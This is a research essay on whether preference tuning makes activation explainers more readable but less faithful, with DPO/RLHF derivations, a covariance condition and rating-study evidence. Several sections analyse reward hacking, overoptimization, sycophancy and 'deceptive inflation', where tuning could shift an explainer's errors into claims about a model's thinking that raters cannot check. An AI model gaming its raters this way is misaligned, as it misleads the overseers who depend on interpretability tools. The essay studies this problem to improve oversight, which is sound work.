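# Does preference tuning make activation explainers more readable but less faithful?

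## Activation explainers, faithfulness and preference tuning

An activation explainer is a tool, usually a language model, that describes in ordinary language what is happening inside another language model, the target model. As the target model processes text, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers updates that list. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. It holds what the network has computed about the text up to that point, but people can't read it because it typically has thousands of entries, and a single entry may mean nothing by itself.

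Developers want activations explained in words because a model's written output is an incomplete record of how the model reached it, and may be getting less complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports for Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason to inspect activations directly. Explanations in English can also be read without the training that older tools require. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of one newer tool, describes the older tools' outputs as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret.

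An explainer's description of an activation needs checking, but a fluent description is easy to believe and hard to verify. If developers trained an explainer on people's ratings of its descriptions, people would presumably like the descriptions more. Whether the descriptions also became more accurate would depend on how well the raters could judge accuracy.

### What the explainers look like

The oldest kind attaches labels to parts of a network. The part may be a single neuron, or it may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

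$$x \approx \sum_i f_i v_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present (zero for most features), and $b$ is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, so the features come without labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. Automated scores then test how well the label predicts the feature's responses. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs at once. Cammarata now disputes that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that most neurons are legible as they stand. Even if that is right, neurons would still need labels.

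An activation oracle answers plain-English questions about a target model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. In one test, the target model hinted at a secret word without ever stating it, and they asked the oracle for the word. The method extends *LatentQA*, which defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Developers train oracles mostly on questions whose answers they already know from the source text.

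A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a short text, together with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. They train the two to make the reconstructed activation match the original as closely as possible. They then used NLAs to look for suspicions that a model does not voice. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test, but the NLA text for its activations described a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

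### Readable, plausible, faithful

An explanation is readable if a person can follow it easily: it is fluent, coherent, concise and free of repetition. People most often confuse two other properties, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the standard treatment, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the program, the judge is worse off than with an explanation that looks like nonsense.

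Jacovi and Goldberg draw a strict rule from this: human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject usefulness as indirect evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking explanations coincide with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides. They also single out systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. They write that plausibility dominates in these systems and faithfulness is not guaranteed.

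Later experiments support this separation. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to explain their own answers on three classification tasks. The explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully or accurately follow the models' decision process.

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and therefore loses something. This helps when studying activation explainers, because "less faithful" is then a meaningful result even if nobody has shown that the explainer was perfectly faithful to begin with. Their ban on human judges needs adjusting, however, because it assumes the explanation concerns a reasoning process that no one can see. Much of what an activation explainer produces concerns the text the target model was reading, and a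 rater who has that text can check it.

### Faithful to what?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An explainer could produce the claim that the text mentions Dallas, that the activation encodes Texas (a word absent from the prompt), or that the model is using Texas to arrive at Austin. The first claim is about the input text, so reading the prompt settles it. The second is about the information in the activation and needs evidence from the activation itself. The third is about the computation the model goes on to perform, and checking it requires intervening on the network. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount how Anthropic researchers did this with Claude Haiku 3.5. They suppressed the Texas feature and replaced it with a California one, and the model answered Sacramento.

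An explainer can do well on one of these checks while failing another. A network discards information as it processes text, so a statement can be true of the text but absent from the activation. An explainer can also recover the text from the activation and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, give the example of a question about which country a person called Alice comes from. The same correct answer could come from the target model's knowledge of Alice, or from the explainer picking up the name "Alice" and supplying the country itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and treats it as a standing problem for evaluation.

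Inferring what a model computes from the information in an activation is just as uncertain. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough to pick out one activation among many and still be wrong about what that activation does, much as "the woman in the green coat" can pick out the surgeon in a waiting room without mentioning surgery. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that there is no ground truth for the underlying computation. Most tests of explainers rely on the input text instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues study confabulation (specific claims that nothing in the input or the activation supports) by checking claims against the passage, and they caution that their results do not cover claims about the model's cognition. The meaning of a reported gain in "faithfulness" therefore depends on the test used.

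### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning trains a model to make preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones. The notation below follows *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). For an activation explainer, the input $x$ is an activation plus any accompanying question, and the output $y$ is an explanation.

Preference tuning starts from a model that can already do the task passably. For each input $x$, the model generates two candidates, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a person or an automated judge picks one. The winner is $y_w$, the loser is $y_l$, and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains all the triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$.

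The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the hidden scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

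In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$, to estimate those hidden scores. They choose $\phi$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collected comparisons. The loss is small when the reward model scores winners well above losers. Then they train the language model itself to earn high reward:

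$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to output $y$ given input $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to the text in its comparison data. The penalty also stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs.

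Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, since both candidates share the same $x$. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model alone. Let $g_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ stand for how much likelier, on a log scale, training has made the output $y$. Then

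$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Minimizing the loss makes winners more likely and losers less likely than they were under the starting version of the model. The effect is strongest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The exact solution also shows how much training can amplify a weak preference. If raters pick explanation A over explanation B 62% of the time, the score gap is 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal tuned model raises the odds of A against B by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, about 1.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{5}$, about 148. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it can still turn a slight preference among raters into a consistent tendency in the model.

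### Where the preferences come from

None of these formulas contains a term for truth, so accuracy can enter only through the choice of $y_w$ over $y_l$. The formulas work the same way whether that choice comes from a person, a judge model or a measurement. A judge model is a language model that developers prompt to grade outputs, and Rafailov and colleagues already mention AI feedback as an alternative to human feedback. With a measurement, the candidate with the better score becomes $y_w$.

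Developers have already tuned activation explainers with judges and measurements. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to a model that reconstructs the source text from an activation. To score a reconstruction, a model answers questions about the passage's gist and details from the reconstruction alone, and a judge grades the answers against the original. A rule-based score for matching names and numbers is added to the judge's grade. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks explanations of SAE features by measuring activation. A language model writes texts to fit each candidate explanation, and the candidate whose texts activate the feature most strongly becomes the preferred one. Plausible explanations whose texts activate the feature less serve as the rejected ones.

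An example adapted from Zhao and colleagues shows how much the source matters. The target model has read a sentence stating that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002. From one activation, an explainer produces two candidates: "the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Mel Brooks", which is vivid but has the wrong host, and "an award ceremony was held", which is vague but true.

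A person who has only the two explanations will probably choose the vivid one, since it is specific and nothing reveals the error. It would also score higher under Zhao and colleagues' scoring. Their name-and-number score is an F1 score, which balances the share of the explanation's names and numbers that are correct against the share of the source's that it recovers. Counting each full name, date and number as one item, the source has five: "54th", the name of the awards, "March 9", "2002" and "Carl Reiner". The vivid candidate has three items, two of them correct, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The vague candidate has none and gets 0. The vivid candidate would also do better on a question about the gist.

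Reconstruction error, the measurement behind NLAs, probably supports the same conclusion, because the name of the awards and the year help to recover the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that the objective doesn't distinguish between claims that lead to the same reconstruction, so naming the wrong host may not increase the error. The wrong name could even help a little, because Brooks was Reiner's longtime comedy partner and so is closely related to the context. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted false claims from NLA explanations, reconstruction got worse by more if the claim was related to the context than if it was unrelated, though the pattern was noisy.

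So the vague but true candidate reliably wins only under a rule that penalizes a false claim more than it rewards several true ones. The sources are easier to tell apart with a third candidate that is identical to the vivid one except that it names Carl Reiner.

| Source of the preference | Wrong host against vague | Wrong host against right host |
|---|---|---|
| Person who reads only the explanations | Wrong host, probably | No basis for choosing |
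| Person who also reads the source sentence | Depends on the instructions | Right host |
| Judge model plus name matching, as in Zhao and colleagues | Wrong host | Right host (name score 0.75 against 0.50) |
| Reconstruction error | Wrong host, probably | Right host only if the name changes the reconstruction |
| Rule that rejects any false claim | Vague | Right host |

Tuning on the first kind of rater would teach an explainer to name a host, whether or not it is the correct one. If the rater can see the source sentence, much of this problem disappears for claims about the text. It remains for claims about the activation or the computation, because the rater has nothing to compare them with.

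No published study found so far tunes an activation explainer on human ratings and then measures the effect on its accuracy, which would settle the question. The closest study with human raters is *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which collected 18,891 pairwise preferences from 1,819 participants, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to them and used that model to train an explainer. However, its explanations are about whether an AI wrote a given text and do not involve activations. Zhao and colleagues and He and colleagues do tune activation explainers, but no human raters chose their preference pairs. The evidence is therefore indirect, and how far it applies depends on how closely each study's source of preference resembles a person reading an explanation of something they cannot see.

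## Theory: when optimizing for ratings costs faithfulness

The argument that human evaluation favors persuasive explanations over accurate ones predates activation explainers. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format, such as a ten-level decision tree, allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the reader, often by being simpler or by fitting what the reader already believes. Herman accepted persuasion in itself, since people can't use an explanation they can't follow. The problem arises when researchers score explanations by how well people understand or trust them. People trust a model more when it matches their expectations, so if those expectations are wrong, past some point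 an explanation scores better by matching the reader's mistaken beliefs, even though it has become less faithful.

Herman expected the effect to build up over time, as researchers publish the methods that score highest, others copy them, and the field drifts towards whatever readers like without anyone intending it. Preference tuning can make the same selection within a single training run. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, and training on ratings creates that incentive.

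Herman's position paper, which has no experiment, argues that the bias appears if readers' expectations predict what they trust. But Herman also states, without any condition, that explanations that best describe the model conflict directly with explanations tailored to the user. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) repeats this claim as a tradeoff between explaining a decision faithfully and explaining it in a way people easily understand. That is too strong as a general rule, because readers with accurate expectations, or with some means of checking, would push explanations towards accuracy. Whether there is a conflict depends on the raters and on what they can see, and a short derivation shows how.

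### The covariance condition

Let $h$ be an activation, $z$ an explanation of it, and $p_0(z\mid h)$ the probability that the starting explainer gives $z$ for $h$. If $r(h,z)$ is the rating, the exact solution given earlier for RLHF and DPO becomes

$$p_\lambda(z\mid h) = \frac{p_0(z\mid h)\,e^{\lambda r(h,z)}}{Z_\lambda(h)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

with $Z_\lambda(h)$ in the role of $Z(x)$. The number $\lambda$ measures optimization pressure. At zero the explainer is untouched, and a smaller $\beta$ means more pressure. Raising $\lambda$ slightly makes an explanation more likely if its rating is above the current average and less likely if it is below:

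$$\frac{d p_\lambda}{d\lambda} = p_\lambda\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\big)$$

Now choose a score $f(h,z)$ from whatever test stands in for faithfulness. Multiplying by $f$ and adding up over all explanations gives the rate at which average faithfulness changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[f r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f, r)$$

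At $\lambda = 0$ this is the covariance over the starting explainer's outputs. Tuning initially lowers faithfulness if the covariance is negative and raises it if positive. If the covariance is zero, there is no first-order change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this condition for a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the algebra works for any score.

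The covariance compares explanations of the same activation. With many activations, we compute it for each one and then average the results. Some activations are easy to explain, and their explanations will tend to be both accurate and well liked. A study that pools ratings across activations could therefore find a positive correlation even if raters preferred the less faithful explanation of every activation.

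Tuning also needs some variety to work on. Suppose $f$ is 1 for a true explanation and 0 for a false one, and the starting explainer gives a true one with probability $p$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_0(f,r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{true}} - \bar r_{\text{false}}\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rating of each kind. If the explainer is nearly always right about an activation, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and biased raters do little harm at first.

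Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the sign predicts the effect of optimization in practice. They took a set of questions containing a user's mistake, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write $N$ replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The experiment used chatbot replies, not explanations of activations, but it suggests that a gap in average reward measured before optimization can predict the direction of the resulting change.

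### A worked example

Take the sentence about the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards again. Suppose the starting explainer gives the vague true text ("an award ceremony was held") 70% of the time and the vivid text that wrongly names Mel Brooks as host 30% of the time. Raters who see only the explanations score the vivid one 1 point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means they choose it in 73% of comparisons. Count a text as faithful if it contains no false claim. The covariance is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times (-1) = -0.21$, and the exact share of true texts after tuning is

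$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

This falls from 70% to about 46% at $\beta = 1$, 24% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 4% at $\beta = 0.25$. Extending the initial slope in a straight line would give 49%, 28% and a negative number, so the covariance indicates the direction of the change but not its size under strong optimization pressure.

Whether tuning raises or lowers measured faithfulness also depends on the test. The vivid text scores 0.50 on the name-and-number F1 described earlier, and the vague one scores 0. With that score as $f$, the covariance is $+0.105$, and the same tuning at $\beta = 1$ raises the average from 0.15 to 0.27. An evaluator using F1 would therefore report that preference tuning had improved faithfulness, while one counting false claims would report that it had reduced it.

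Now give the raters the source sentence. They catch the false host with probability $q$ and deduct 2 points when they do, so the vivid text's average advantage shrinks from 1 to $1 - 2q$. The share of true texts after tuning becomes:

| Chance of catching the false claim ($q$) | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 24% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 46% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
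| 0.75 | 79% | 86% | 95% |
| 1 | 86% | 95% | 99% |

More optimization produces more false texts when $q$, the probability that a rater catches an error, is below 0.5, and fewer when it is above 0.5. More generally, if vividness earns $b$ points and a caught error loses $d$, the threshold is $q = b/d$. Raters who penalize errors less therefore have to catch more of them for optimization to reduce false texts. If $d$ is smaller than $b$, even catching every error isn't enough, because raters would prefer the vivid text knowing it was false.

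### Claims that raters can and cannot check

The size of $q$ depends mostly on what the claim is about. A rater who has the source can check claims about the input. Raters will still miss some errors when passages are long or when they hurry, but a developer can raise $q$ by paying raters to check more carefully.

Even a careful rater can't check a claim about the target model's unspoken thinking, such as that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such claims unverifiable because nobody can observe what the model believes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about decision processes in general, and says that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people can't judge faithfulness and,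 for the same reason, can't supply training labels for it.

Raters might still mark down claims about thinking that seem wrong, but this helps only if false claims lose points more often than true ones. Let $q_F$ be the chance that a rater deducts 2 points from a false vivid claim, and $q_T$ the chance of the same deduction from a true competitor. The false claim's advantage is then $1 - 2(q_F - q_T)$. If the rater is guessing, $q_F = q_T$ and the advantage remains 1.

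Judging explanations by plausibility can also be worse than guessing, because some true claims look absurd. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before the prompt offered any plausible cue. A rater who had read the prompt could reasonably have penalized that explanation as confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples that supported it, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. Raters who penalize such claims would reward explanations that agree with a faulty picture of the model, as Herman feared.

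Claims about thinking can be tested indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared how often NLA explanations mentioned evaluation in safety tests and in ordinary use, and found more mentions in the tests, as expected. But that comparison needs many explanations, so a rater can't use it to choose between two explanations of one activation, as a preference pair requires.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. It assumes that raters form beliefs about the unseen part and score the outcome by its expected value under those beliefs. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF then maximizes how good the outcome looks to the rater. The paper proves that when the resulting behavior is worse than the best achievable, it involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means looking better than the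 facts warrant, as when a software assistant hides error messages from a failed installation. Overjustification means sacrificing actual performance to make a good impression, as when the assistant clutters its output with verbose logs. An activation explainer could inflate by making confident claims about the model's thoughts. It could overjustify by filling its limited space with quotations from the source, which look like evidence but may reveal little about the activation.

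If raters can check only some claims, tuning on their ratings may shift errors to the claims they can't check. Suppose the explainer starts with 70% vague truths, 15% vivid falsehoods about the text and 15% vivid falsehoods about the model's thinking. Raters catch every error about the text and none about the thinking, so the three kinds score 0, −1 and 1 respectively. At $\beta = 0.5$, falsehoods about the text fall to 1% and falsehoods about the thinking rise to 61%. An evaluator who checked explanations only against the text would see a large improvement. Errors in checkable claims would also become too rare to serve as a warning about the rest. They currently do serve as one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it natural to distrust NLA claims about cognition because the claims about the text are so often wrong.

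The formula may underestimate faithfulness here because it adjusts each explanation separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so penalizing invented names could make the explainer more cautious about everything. We can't tell from the derivation whether this would happen.

### When more pressure reverses a gain

A positive covariance at the start guarantees improvement only when tuning is light. The explainer's outputs change as tuning proceeds, so $\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f, r)$ changes too and can become negative. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same kind of rule for an input distribution that shifts towards high proxy scores, where the proxy can keep rising while the true value stalls or falls.

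Suppose that half of an explainer's outputs are wrong and dull (rating 0), 49% are right (rating 1) and 1% are spectacular fabrications (rating 3). The initial covariance between rating and correctness is about $+0.24$, so the raters favor accuracy on average. Tuning at $\beta = 1$ raises the share of right explanations from 49% to 66%. The share is only 44% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 2% at $\beta = 0.25$, where nearly all outputs are fabrications. A pilot study that rated 50 explanations from the untuned explainer would have a 60% chance of including no fabrications.

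*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyzes this problem for language models that stand in for expert judges. A judge model can agree with the experts on typical outputs but overrate a few rare bad ones, and training then pushes the model being trained toward those outputs. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels on ordinary outputs did not fix the problem, but labels on outputs chosen to cover what training might favor reduced it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by the same pattern, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below its starting level.

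The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized language models against those. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

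$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The peak comes at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their training settings.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods like DPO, so removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't fix a reward whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026)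 measures how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model risks over-optimization without any additional gain.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward stands in for the raters' judgment. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because labelers may pick options that only appear to match what they want. An activation explainer therefore has two gaps, one between the reward model and the raters and another between the raters and the truth. Collecting more ratings narrows only the first gap. An explainer optimized well past the peak could produce explanations that people like less and that are also less faithful.

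### Noisy raters, learned rewards and imperfect training

The derivation assumes that every explanation has a known rating and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real raters are inconsistent, but their random errors average out, so they matter less than a shared bias. Aouad and colleagues randomized the preferences so that 33.6% of the labels were reversed, and the gain still grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted. Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater objects. Suppose a caught error lowers the rating by 4 points instead of 2. With averaged scores, raters need to catch 25% of false claims for the sign to flip. With comparisons they need to catch about 34%, because a rater who strongly objects to the false text still casts only one vote against it.

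A learned reward model adds errors because it must predict ratings for explanations nobody rated. If raters usually prefer specific explanations, it may reward specificity everywhere, even on activations where a rater would have caught the mistake. Shapira and colleagues can guarantee that a bias among raters carries over to the reward only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error. If the raters read the source sentence but the reward model receives only the explanation, it can't distinguish a false host from a true one. Raters marking down false hosts would then teach it to mildly penalize naming any host.

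Developers usually stop training well short of the exact solution, so the percentages above probably overstate the shift for a given $\beta$. But the exact solution only reweights explanations that the starting explainer could already produce, so any explanation with probability zero stays at zero. Actual training changes the parameters that all explanations share, and it can make new kinds of explanation common, faithful or not.

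Researchers can at least estimate the starting covariance before they tune anything. They would sample several explanations of each activation, have people rate them, and score the same explanations on a faithfulness test.

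## Rating studies: do people prefer faithful explanations?

No published study found so far has measured that covariance for explanations of activations. The closest design is in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models' explanations of their own answers. People rated several explanations of the same input, and the study scored each one on whether a reader could use it to predict what else the model would say, as a stand-in for faithfulness.

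### Precision and plausibility

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers no, the explanation has given the reader a false picture of the model. The follow-up question is called a counterfactual, and the property being tested is counterfactual simulatability. For an explanation $e$, let $C^*$ be the set of counterfactuals to which the explanation implies some answer. If $h_e(x')$ is the answer the reader infers for the counterfactual $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer, then

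$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

which is the share of correct predictions. A second score covers how widely the explanation applies:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(x', x'')\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity of two counterfactuals from $C^*$, for example the overlap in their words. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly" because it answers a wider range of questions. Generality and precision were almost unrelated in the results.

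Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, and in Stanford Human Preference the model picks which of two replies to a post people preferred. Each model gave its explanation either before or after its answer. Language models wrote the counterfactuals, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the preference task. Human annotators inferred the answers for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 inferred them for the preference task, where it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Precision was 77% to 84% on StrategyQA and 85% to 93% on the preference task, where guessing would give about 50%.

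An explanation can be true and well argued and still mislead readers about how a model will answer related questions. For example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. This suggests that pork belly would also be hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 said it isn't.

To test whether people prefer more precise explanations, Chen and colleagues asked annotators to rate four explanations of each input for plausibility, meaning factual correctness and logical coherence. They calculated the correlation between ratings and precision separately for each input, then averaged the correlations so that easy inputs could not inflate the result. The average was +0.012 (Pearson), or +0.021 using ranks (Spearman). Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at +0.388 and +0.376, so they agreed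 to some extent about which explanations were good, but their ratings were almost unrelated to precision. The published abstract concludes that "naively optimizing human approvals (e.g., RLHF) may be insufficient".

The numbers support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that RLHF would make explanations less faithful, because a covariance of zero implies no first-order change in either direction. Suppose the precision of different explanations of one input has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. A correlation of 0.012 then gives a covariance of 0.24 points, so tuning at $\beta = 1$ would move precision from 80% to about 80.2%. Even if the precision scores were as unreliable as a single annotator's ratings, the usual correction for measurement noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.03.

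The study could still have missed a loss of faithfulness. With four explanations per input, it shows how raters treat ordinary explanations, but it would seldom include the rare, striking fabrications that come to dominate under strong optimization. The raters also judged claims about the world, such as what Moroccans eat, so they could draw on general knowledge that raters of activation explanations would lack.

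Related work also found that explanations can sound right without being right. Some of the self-explanations that Randl and colleagues compared with human judgement were counterfactual, meaning that a model rewrote the input in a way that should change its answer. When the researchers ran these rewrites, some didn't change the answer. Generating many candidates and keeping those that passed this check solved the problem without human judgement of the explanations.

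Yes/no questions differ greatly from the free text that activation explainers produce. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer outputs by splitting each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event" for a news summary. Precision is the share of these units that appear in the model's output for a new input. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.81 to 0.89 on news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 on medical suggestions. The medical figures are less certain because GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, and it split only 57% of the medical ones correctly, against 96% for news. The study shows that faithfulness varies greatly between the two tasks, but nobody rated the explanations for plausibility, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice.

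### Evidence that explanations help

Precision has a weakness as a measure of faithfulness. A reader may predict the model's answer from general knowledge and ignore the explanation, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by measuring predictions with and without the explanation. Their normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

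$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 30%. A negative value means that the explanations mislead.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each pair matched an original question with a counterfactual, an existing case that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five language models predicted how the tested models would answer the counterfactuals. Every tested model's explanations improved these predictions, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over the tested models, the NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

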